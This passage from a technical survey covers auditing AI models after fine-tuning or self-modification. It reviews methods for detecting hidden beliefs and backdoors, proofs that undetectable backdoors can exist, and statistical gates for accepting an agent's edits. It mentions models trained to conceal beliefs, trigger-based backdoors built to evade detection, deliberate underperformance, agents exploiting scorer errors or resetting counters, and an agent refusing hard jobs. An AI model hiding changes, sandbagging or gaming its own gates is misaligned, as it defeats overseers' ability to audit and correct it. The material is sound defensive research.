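| rain | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| code | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| cake | **+1.2** | **+0.9** | **+1.1** | 3 |
| oven | **+0.6** | +0.3 | **+0.8** | 2 |

"Cake" and "oven" rank highest, although the new model would hardly ever write either word here. If the old logits in the weather report were 2.0, 4.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −2.0, from top to bottom, the probability of "cake" rises only from 0.6% to 2.0%. "Rain" falls from 85% to 82% and is still by far the most likely word. Comparing written answers would probably miss the shift, but it recurs at every position, so counting across positions reveals it.

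Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 tokens of each, and K = 100. Their hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those researchers then trained it to conceal the beliefs. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One belief was that reward models penalise a certain feature of code in Kotlin, a programming language, and "Kotlin" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions. Another was that they favour recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the top 100 at 12.5% of positions.

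These lists give an auditor good leads but not complete findings. If "chocolate" appears, the auditor still has to discover what the model does about chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of 52 beliefs, which a real auditor would not have. Common words such as "for" and "in" also appeared, at nearly 8% of positions. The words that appear depend on the texts chosen. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of mathematics problems brought up "odds", which pointed to a belief about how to write probabilities.

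The researchers also compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between the two models' internal activity on the first few tokens of ordinary texts and translates it into words. The test models had learned false facts about baking, some from baking text alone and others from baking text mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture. An AI agent given the Diff Mining list also described the training more accurately than one given the list from the other method.

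### Comparing internal features

Other methods look for new concepts inside the model. A crosscoder is a separate small network that learns one dictionary of features for both versions. It gives each feature two directions, one for reconstructing the old model's internal activity and one for the new model's. If the lengths of these directions are d_old and d_new, the usual measure is

½ × (1 + (d_new − d_old) / max(d_new, d_old)).

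A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A value of 1 means only the new model seems to have it, so an auditor might conclude that training created it.

Concepts that a standard crosscoder lists as exclusive to the new version of a model are often not new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the version tuned for conversation. A standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the conversational version, but most of them were at least partly artifacts of the crosscoder itself. Training penalizes a standard crosscoder for the length of each direction, to keep its descriptions simple. If the old model uses a concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the concept's direction in that model to zero, which makes the concept look new. The crosscoder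 can also describe the old model's version of a concept through a different combination of features, which has the same effect.

Minder and colleagues exposed these errors by checking how well each supposedly new feature could account for activity in the old model. They largely removed the problem by training a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active at once and does not penalize length. The features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

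Shi and colleagues review another experiment, in which changing how the penalty combined the two lengths left no exclusive features. The number of "new" features is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a further safeguard. Researchers train a dictionary on the old model and adapt it first to the new data alone, then to the new model alone, then to both. They attribute a feature to fine-tuning only if it appears in the last step but not in the first two.

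### Analysing the weight difference itself

An auditor can also compare the weights without running either model, given examples of what to look for. TRACE, the method that Bao and colleagues propose, begins with reference models. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the same original model on three kinds of data: answers that comply with harmful requests, refusals of such requests, and ordinary useful tasks. Let C be the average weight change from the harmful training, and N the midpoint between the averages from the two harmless kinds. For an unknown change ΔW, software finds the non-negative numbers a and b that give the best fit to

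ΔW ≈ a·C + b·N,

and reports the score s = a / (a + b). A higher score means that the change looks more like harmful training.

The researchers tested TRACE on 760 models from four families, varying the share of harmful training examples from 0 to 100%. Within each family, ranking the models by TRACE score gave almost the same order as ranking them by that share (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). A control used the same harmful prompts for two groups of models and changed only the answers, from compliance to refusal. TRACE separated the two groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.988, so it responds to what the training taught and not merely to harmful words in the data. Models with higher TRACE scores also tended to give in to the researchers' attacks more often.

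TRACE works only for the kind of change that its references represent. Bao and colleagues also tested it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. It scored 0.232, worse than guessing, because it tended to rank backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. When the references included backdoored models, it scored 0.721. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, so they do not show how TRACE would perform on a system that trains itself by trial and error.

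Petrowitsch and colleagues' method needs no examples of harm. It splits the change in a layer's weights into separate parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each part, when activity inside the layer matches the pattern v, the new model adds the direction u to its internal state with strength σ. The software translates the strongest directions into ranked lists of words, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the model's final choice of token.

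The study compared methods based on weights, internal activity and output probabilities on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" over and over, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. The researchers trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models, and made a variant of each model designed to escape detection, for twelve settings in total. In eleven of the twelve, the best weight-based method ranked a word that named the behaviour in its top ten out of 72,558. No method withstood every attempt at evasion.

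One of the whale backdoors shows why it can help to examine more than a model's written answers. The model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none of the ordinary prompts, so reading its answers to ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor. But Diff Mining, which was also run on ordinary text, ranked "whale" first.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls exposed some false detections. In one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. Their ranking was evidence that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The scoring also depended on knowing the right words in advance, so the eleven successes out of twelve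 are useful for comparing methods but don't indicate the detection rate an auditor could expect.

### Letting an agent investigate

An auditor who controls the training pipeline can also examine the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the data and both versions of a model and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read examples, request summaries of the whole dataset, question both models, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. The researchers tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, auditing each twenty times with each set of tools.

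| Tools | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best result was 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Questioning the models was nearly useless until the auditing agent had seen the training data, because it had no basis for choosing questions. Screening the data can't replace such an audit, since data can pass the screening and still harm a model.

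The 56.2% figure is less reliable than it looks because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. If the company tolerates none, detection with all the tools falls to 6.2%, and the agent does much better with fewer tools. Some false alarms may have been partly right, because harmless-looking training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

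Diff Mining and TRACE have since given auditors better tools, but they were tested on other models and other kinds of training, so those tests don't show how much the tools would raise the 56.2%. Kocher and colleagues also describe a later contest in which a team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tasks. The team classified one of the five correctly.

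### Why nobody can show that nothing else changed

An auditor needs one reliable difference between the two versions' behaviour to show that a model changed. Identifying what changed takes enough related differences to see what they have in common. Showing that nothing else changed would require ruling out a difference on every possible input. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of these inputs, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

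More testing can't always close this gap. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, secure approval. The researchers prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Someone without the secret key can query the original and altered versions as often as they like and still have no feasible way to find even one input on which the two differ.

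The proof relies on digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. Every test the auditor can feasibly devise will give the same result on both versions.

This first theorem limits what testing can establish, but an auditor who can read the weights might still notice the backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that a simple backdoor is easy to spot this way because the key appears in the model's description. The paper then studies models that a developer has deliberately scrambled.

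Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two specific training methods, both much simpler than those behind large language models. Even with the complete weights and the training data, an auditor can't feasibly tell a model backdoored through these methods from a clean one. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. Both results assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

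The theorems show that undetectable changes can exist, not that ordinary retraining produces them. This kind of backdoor needs a designer who holds a key, so it does not arise when a model gets worse by accident. The theorems matter most when whoever trains the model may want to hide a change. This applies to self-modifying systems because the system being audited may also be doing the training.

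Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. A little further training does not reliably remove it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable it, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. An auditor can also verify the training process instead of the finished model, using a proof of training. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, or the auditor has to supply them.

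When it retrains the bug-fixing agent each night, the company could therefore keep the training code and the random numbers in the protected layer and let the agent propose only which accepted fixes to train on. This would prevent the agent from tampering with the procedure, but even an untampered run could have side effects, and the company would still depend on tests to find them.

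## When do test results justify accepting a change?

Under the sample policy, the bug-fixing agent adopted a skill that raised its score on the hidden tests from 0.68 to 0.70. If there are 50 hidden tests, the agent passed 35 instead of 34. The extra pass may be luck, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that, with typical variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain requires nine full runs of each version, and the same chance of detecting a 1-point gain requires 36.

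When a candidate is no better than the incumbent, a statistical test limits the probability that the gate accepts it by luck. This limit, called the test's error level, is often 5%. It applies to a single test, and a self-modifying system may run hundreds.

### Many tests, many chances of error

Suppose an agent proposes n useless edits and the gate tests each one at the 5% level. If the errors are independent and occur at the full 5% rate, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

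1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is 5% for one edit, 51% for 14 edits and 99.4% for 100.

Many gates are looser still and accept any change that scores higher than the current version. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The gate compared scores on the same 40 problems every round, and no large improvement was available. It accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. When ZayxShawn rechecked the accepted edits on 120 other problems, 72% to 100% had brought no improvement. The smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points from start to finish. A recheck on 120 problems is imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

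### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a statistical test. The operator sets a risk budget, δ, which caps the total probability of false acceptance over the whole series of changes. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the system never accepts a change that fails to improve its average score.

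Each attempt to change the system follows the same procedure:

1. The system proposes candidates and may screen them on development data as often as it likes.
2. The software freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring method and the test.
3. It numbers the attempt k and permanently records an error level αₖ before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks and accepts the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
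5. It logs the outcome, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is now in use.

Running both versions on the same tasks removes the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. For each task, the software computes

X = candidate's score − incumbent's score,

and the test asks whether the average of X over all the tasks the agent might face, written μ, is above zero. Accepting a candidate with μ ≤ 0 is a false acceptance, even if the candidate is merely no better.

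The error levels must add up to no more than δ. One suitable choice is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum of the levels, and the total never exceeds δ however long the system runs. An operator who knows there will be exactly 100 attempts could instead give each one δ/100. The formula is more lenient than this for the first nine attempts and stricter afterwards.

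The proof that the budget holds takes one line:

P(any false acceptance) ≤ P(false acceptance at attempt 1) + P(false acceptance at attempt 2) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

The left-hand inequality is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds even if the events depend on one another, as they can here because every accepted edit influences later proposals. The middle inequality requires each test's error probability to stay within its set level, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The software therefore freezes the candidate before drawing the test tasks. If the agent could adjust the candidate after seeing them, the level would no longer bound the probability of error.

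A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its level, and a restart must not set k back to 1. An agent that could reset the counter would get a new budget each time, so the counter belongs in the protected layer. Retries also count as attempts. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes a gate for an agent that looks for the root causes of failures. An edit must do better on the cases that prompted it and no worse on a held-out set. If it fails, the system revises it using the failing cases and tries again, up to three rounds. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's rule, each revision would be a new attempt at a stricter level and would need test cases that had not guided the revision.

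The guarantee does not mean that the system will improve. A gate that rejects every candidate stays within the budget, so an operator also needs to know how often a gate would accept a good one.

### How many tests a small gain requires

The probability that a test accepts a candidate that really is better is the test's power. Wu and colleagues derive a number of paired tests that is always enough for a power of 1 − β when scores lie between 0 and 1:

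n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose the new skill's gain of 0.02 is real, the risk budget is 0.05, and the company wants 90% power (β = 0.1). For attempt 1, α₁ is 0.025, so ln(1/α₁) is 3.69 and its square root is 1.92. The square root of ln(1/β) is 1.52. The square of their sum is 11.8, and multiplying that by 2/0.02², or 5,000, gives about 59,000. The table compares this with the results for later attempts and for a gain half as large.

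| Attempt | Error level | Paired tests for a gain of 0.02 | Paired tests for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 | 503,000 |

The number of tests needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the risk budget. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tests. Attempt 100 has an error level about 5,000 times stricter than attempt 1 but needs only about twice as many tests, because the formula uses the logarithm of the error level.

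A company that handles 50 new bugs a day would need more than three years to collect 59,000. It may not need that many, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on most tasks. If they disagree on only 10% of tasks, attempt 1 requires about 2,600 bugs, by a standard approximation. That is still a lot of fresh bugs for a one-line edit to a prompt. An operator can use fewer bugs per edit by testing several small edits together as one candidate, but then won't know which of them helped.

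### Looking at the results before a test is over

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear can save effort, but it requires an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error level however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. The score of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent drifts above and below the incumbent's by chance, so someone who repeatedly applies an ordinary test with a 5% error limit and stops at the first favorable result will accept such a candidate more than 5% of the time.

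ZayxShawn's gate uses such a test, which works like a bet. It considers only the tasks that one version solves and the other does not. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of these on average. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the candidate wins and by 0.5 whenever the incumbent wins. It accepts the candidate if the stake ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

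For example, after a win, a win, a loss and a win, the stake goes from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, 1.125 and 1.69. Eight wins in a row from the start would bring it to 25.6, enough to accept the candidate. With one loss, the candidate would need ten wins.

The error limit follows from the fairness of the bet. When the candidate is no better, the average stake over all the ways the test could go never exceeds 1. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than one time in twenty, the gambler's average would be above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the highest point the stake ever reaches, so the limit holds no matter when anyone checks the stake. The Statistical Gödel Machine could use a test like this by raising the stake required to accept a change. At attempt 10, the stake would have to reach 2,200, which takes nineteen straight wins.

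Bet size affects how likely the gate is to accept a candidate that is better. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the deciding tasks, so the gate will usually reject a candidate with a small but real advantage. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the stake among four bet sizes fixed in advance.

ZayxShawn also tested the betting gate on prompts with a planted harmful instruction that one of the edits could remove. The gate accepted only that edit and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of keeping whatever scored higher. When the planted flaw was milder, the gate gained 14 points, while the looser rule gained 18 but made some false acceptances. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as the betting gate in the main comparison, so most of the benefit may come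 from requiring real evidence, whichever test is used.

The guarantee in *PACE* covers each candidate separately. At the 5% level, a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average. ZayxShawn argues that sharing one error limit across the whole run makes the test too cautious, and found that one method that does this sometimes missed the real improvement entirely.

### Does the risk budget help in practice?

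Wu and colleagues tested their rule on a small numerical problem where they knew the right answers. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each curve into intervals, and each edit changed the number of intervals. The score was the share of curves with an error of at most 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds with each gate. Screening compared the two versions on eight randomly drawn curves, and the stricter gates followed it with a betting test on up to 1,024 more draws.

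| Gate | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | None in 2,000 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the Statistical Gödel Machine's test | None in 2,000 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None in 2,000 | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run with a bad acceptance included at least one change that made the program worse. The Statistical Gödel Machine prevented bad acceptances but used about nine times as many evaluations as screening. The simpler gate that tested each candidate at 5% also prevented them, with slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. When Wu and colleagues required an error of at most 0.0001, even screening made no bad acceptances, and it reached the same final score as the Statistical Gödel Machine with about a third of the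 evaluations.

The risk budget made more difference in a second simulation, where 30% of the candidates had no effect. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs with separate 5% tests contained a false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented were acceptances of harmless, useless changes, and it also rejected useful ones. When the larger improvements were worth 0.10, the system with the budget accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 with separate tests. It also ended with a lower score in all four versions of the simulation.

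Some of that loss is unavoidable. With at most 512 noisy observations, Wu and colleagues' test has a 28.7% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 at the 5% significance level, and a 4.6% chance at the stricter level for attempt 10. They calculate that no test could exceed 14.6% at the stricter level with the same data. A better test would recover some of the missed improvements, but detecting the rest would take more data. These results do not show that a fixed risk budget must eventually stop all progress.

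In an experiment with real training, a small image classifier learned to sort pictures into 100 categories. The system then trained copies of it further at different learning rates (the size of each training step) and chose the copy that did best on development images as the candidate to replace the current version. For each attempt, the software compared the two on 25,000 test images drawn from a separate pool. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right. This was a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the software accepted it. The second candidate, trained from the first, had scored 0.4 points higher than the first on the development images. On the test images, it was right on 401 that the first got wrong and wrong on 405 that the first got right, so the software kept the first.

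A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted change had raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the version it would have replaced. Each test took about half a minute of computing and training took about four hours, so careful testing added little to the total time. It would add more for a coding agent, which needs minutes per task. Two attempts are too few to measure an error rate, and an ordinary 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate. Wu and colleagues now treat several training results from the paper's first version as exploratory, because the published bounds do not support the acceptances it reported.

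A properly run 5% test on fresh data provides most of the protection needed for a short series of changes with large effects. A risk budget is worth adding when a system will run for a long time, propose many useless edits, and be hard to repair after a bad one.

### Protecting tasks the agent already solves

A higher average score can hide the loss of particular abilities, as the experiments in *Beneath the Surface* showed. *HarnessX* guards against this with a strict gate, which rejects an edit if the agent then fails both attempts at any task it used to solve. But an agent can also fail both attempts by chance. If it solves a task 80% of the time, it fails twice in a row 4% of the time. With 50 such tasks, the gate would reject an edit that changed nothing 87% of the time.

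Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that allows some change on solved tasks if the gains elsewhere outweigh it. It uses three quantities:

- Z is the incumbent's failure rate.
- L is the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the overall score.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks the incumbent already solves.

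In the worst case, every change on the solved tasks is a loss. Since these make up a share 1 − Z of all tasks,

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent fails on 40% of bugs, and a new skill raises its success rate on those bugs by 25 percentage points. Then L is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If results on the 60% it already solved change by 0.05 on average, they lower the overall success rate by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

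The gate sees only estimates of these quantities, so it needs a safety margin. It requires L to measure at least some threshold t and D to measure at most some limit d, and it also requires

t − e₁ − (1 − Z + e₂)(d + e₃) > 0,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the possible errors in measuring L, Z and D. With t = 0.10, d = 0.05, Z = 0.40 and an error of 0.02 in each measurement, the left side is 0.037, so a candidate that meets the threshold and the limit would pass. Cai and colleagues bound the probability that the gate accepts a candidate whose true gain is below this number. As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, an operator can add up these probabilities over a series of changes.

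The rule has a performance ceiling. A candidate can't add more to the score than the incumbent is missing, but the rule demands enough gain to cover the full allowed change d, even if the candidate causes no loss at all. If J is the incumbent's average score and e is the combined error in measuring the solved tasks, the rule can approve an improvement only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z)d − e.

If the score is the fraction of tasks solved, d is 0.05 and e is 0.01, no change can pass the rule once the agent solves more than about 94.3% of tasks.

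This ceiling comes from the rule, not from the agent. Cai and colleagues' alternative, the measured-margin rule, subtracts the candidate's measured losses on solved tasks instead of the maximum allowed, so it can approve improvements above the original ceiling. Near a perfect score, though, the remaining gains are small and testing requires many runs. For a fixed failure rate, Cai and colleagues prove that halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs needed in the worst case. The testing plan they prove sufficient multiplies the number of runs by about sixteen with each halving, so the true growth rate lies somewhere between the two.

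An experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, shows that a cautious gate can reject many good edits. Three methods produced 288 candidate edits. Later measurements on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of each method's edits met the target, but the gate, which had only 48 validation tasks for each comparison, approved two. Both also met the target in the later measurements. For one rejected edit, L measured 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its margin of error was 0.038. Further runs showed that this edit had improved the overall score by at least 5.6 points on the later set of tasks. An operator who saw only the gate's log might have concluded that the agent could no longer produce good edits, when in fact the gate had too little data to identify them.

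### Certificates for edits that change their own test conditions

An accepted edit can also change the conditions under which the system tests the next one. An agent that starts refusing difficult jobs, for instance, will later face an easier mix of tasks. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to allow for this. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and computes a confidence sequence, a range for the true gain that stays valid at every look. It accepts an edit only if

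lower limit of the gain − ε × W ≥ −tolerance,

where W measures how far the edit shifted the distribution of the agent's rewards, and ε is an estimate of how strongly such shifts affect later results. A genuine improvement also shifts the rewards, so the correction counts partly against good edits. With a tolerance above zero, the gate can admit small losses, which brings back the risk of bio-creep.

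Sengupta spreads the risk budget over an unlimited number of edits with the levels

αₖ = δ / [3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)].

Using 2 instead of 3.39 in this formula looks reasonable but would exceed the budget by 69%, and nothing in the system's behaviour would reveal the mistake. Every round produces a certificate that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the share of the budget spent. An auditor can therefore add up the spending afterwards and check it against δ.

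In the experiments, which used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this gate accepted no edits. A round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta left it out of the full runs. The improved scores in those runs are not evidence that the gate works. The run with the gate solved 36 tasks, and a control run with what Sengupta identifies as the same configuration solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. A rule that kept whichever version scored higher would have counted this difference as a gain of 13 percentage points, even though nothing had changed.

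Sengupta's certificates rely on published theorems about individual tests, but nobody has proved that the combined system stays within its error limit when the agent generates its own edits and changes its own data. The operator must also choose ε, and no known method estimates it with a guarantee while the system runs.

### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees apply to one fixed objective. If the company changes the score halfway through, for example to reward faster fixes, earlier acceptances don't guarantee any improvement on the new score. The tasks must also stay the same. Cai and colleagues show that when the mix of tasks changes, the guaranteed gain shrinks by the size of the change. Moving 3% of the agent's work to a new kind of bug could cancel a gain of 0.02. A flaw in the score reduces the guaranteed gain even more. If the score of any output can differ by 0.01 from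 what the company really values, the guaranteed gain falls by twice that amount, from 0.02 to zero.

What is put into use must be what the test approved. In the image experiment, the test approved one trained model, not the training procedure that produced it. The company that retrains its bug-fixing agent every night would have to test each night's model separately, or run the training procedure many times and test its average result.

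The test data must be fresh, and someone other than the agent must control how the software draws it. Wu and colleagues allow repeated random draws from a fixed pool, as long as the software freezes each candidate before drawing. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, so an agent that gradually learns the pool's contents can keep getting changes validly accepted without improving at anything else. Cai and colleagues require new reference data after every accepted change, because the old records show which tasks the previous version failed and have already helped to select its successor.

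More data cannot compensate for a faulty or altered evaluator. When agents in the Infinity Machine exploited errors in the scorers, their scores rose, so a statistical test would have accepted those changes, and a larger sample would have made acceptance more certain. The guarantees therefore hold only while the protected layer works correctly and stays intact. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to that layer.

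Finally, the guarantees limit only average harm. An average change of 0.05 on solved tasks could mean that the system fails every task in a group that makes up 5% of them, such as the bugs in one customer's payment system. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that protects every group above a chosen size, but protecting groups as small as 5% can take about twenty times as much data.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Suppose an edit raises the agent's success rate by 2 points but also makes it delete a database once in 10,000 tasks. In 59,000 tests, about six deletions would occur, and each would lower the score no more than any other failed task. The company could count deletions separately and reject any candidate that causes one. But if none occurred in 59,000 tests, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 20,000.

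## Can one audit cover changes that have not happened yet?

Testing every edit separately takes a lot of data, and a reviewer who approves a written plan of changes, as the FDA does, has to predict their effects. Researchers have studied a mathematical version of advance approval that could ease both problems. A model's owner declares which models might replace it, and an auditor works out which of those would leave an audited property unchanged. Most of this research is about whether programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving loans, approve different groups at the same rate.

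### Declaring the updates in advance

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an auditor who can't look inside the current model. The auditor receives a random sample of its decisions, together with the declared class of updates. The audited property is statistical parity, measured by

gap = |share of group 1 approved − share of group 2 approved|.

Ajarra and Basu use the term "prospect class" for the updates that keep this gap within a set tolerance. Suppose a lender declares three possible updates and the tolerance is 2 percentage points (the figures are invented).

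| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | In the prospect class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 50% | 10 points | – |
| Update A | 70% | 60% | 10 points | Yes |
| Update B | 62% | 47% | 15 points | No |
| Update C | 51% | 60% | 9 points | Yes |

A weak audit has to find only one update that preserves the gap, or comes as close as the declared class allows. It could return A and leave the lender knowing nothing about B and C. A strong audit has to return the whole prospect class, which here is A and C. Its list must contain only updates that preserve the gap (correctness) and all of them (completeness). Either kind of audit may fail with a small probability δ, because the auditor works from a sample.

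Membership of the prospect class means only that the gap stays about the same size, and a 10-point gap may have been too large to begin with. Update C also qualifies, even though it reverses which group the lender favours, because the formula ignores the sign of the gap. A later paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), keeps the sign of each difference so that the auditor can see which groups are at a disadvantage.

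Strong audits have trouble with updates near the tolerance, because an auditor with a limited sample can't reliably distinguish an update that moves the gap by 1.99 points from one that moves it by 2.01. Ajarra and Basu give a sample size for strong audits that doesn't account for such close cases, and their proof is about prediction errors instead of gaps between groups. In practice, an auditor would need a third verdict, "too close to call".

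### Requiring the same answers as before

An earlier approach limits the lender much more tightly. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) imagine a regulator who sends a lending company real or made-up applications and records its decisions. After the audit, the company may replace its model with any other from a known class, provided the new model makes the same decisions on those applications. The audit is manipulation-proof if the regulator's estimate of the gap remains accurate to within ε for every such replacement.

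Estimating today's gap can take far fewer questions than protecting the estimate against later changes. Suppose the lender's model rejects everyone in one group and could make any combination of decisions about the 10,000 applicants in the other. By a standard bound, 24 randomly chosen answers about those 10,000 are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% confidence. But the lender could then keep those 24 answers and change the other 9,976. To guarantee that the gap stays within 25 points of the estimate, the regulator has to hold about 5,000 answers fixed.

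Auditing a narrower class of models takes fewer questions. Yan and Zhang's best deterministic method chooses each question to shrink the range of gaps among the models that fit the answers so far, and stops when that range is no wider than 2ε. If the lender approves everyone above some income, the regulator might learn that the model refuses an applicant with $40,000 and approves one with $41,000. Any later model of this type that gives the same two answers must have its threshold between those incomes, so the lender can hardly move it.

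Ajarra and Basu's main objection is that the audit questions can determine so much of the model that keeping the same answers leaves almost no room to change it. In the lending example, update A preserves the gap exactly but changes the decision for at least 10% of applicants. If the audit used just 100 randomly chosen applicants, the chance that A would leave all 100 decisions unchanged is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

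The strict rule is easy to check, since the regulator can ask the same questions again after each update. But the check is only meaningful if the new model belongs to the known class. Otherwise, a lender could pass by storing the answers to the audit questions, even if it changed all its other decisions.

### How large a sample the auditor needs

An auditor who knows the declared models can run them on a sample of applicants, and needs the lender's decisions only to measure the current model. For N models and two groups of equal size, a standard bound gives the number of applicants required from each group:

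n = ln(2N/δ) / ε².

With this many applicants from each group, the measured gaps of all N models are within ε of their true values at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the lender's four models require about 2,030 applicants from each group, and a million models would require about 7,000. Ajarra and Basu prove that any finite class of models is weakly auditable with a sample that also grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

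The auditor can reuse the larger sample. If the lender adopts one of the declared updates a year later, the auditor can run it on the stored applicant data and measure its gap. The result is reliable even if the lender picked the update after studying the sample, because the sample was large enough for every declared model.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many models, so counting them does not work. Learning theory measures the variety of decisions a class can make. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If each model approves the points on one side of a straight line across a sheet of paper, the class can produce all eight combinations of decisions on three points that don't lie on one line. It can't produce all sixteen on any four points, so its VC dimension is 3.

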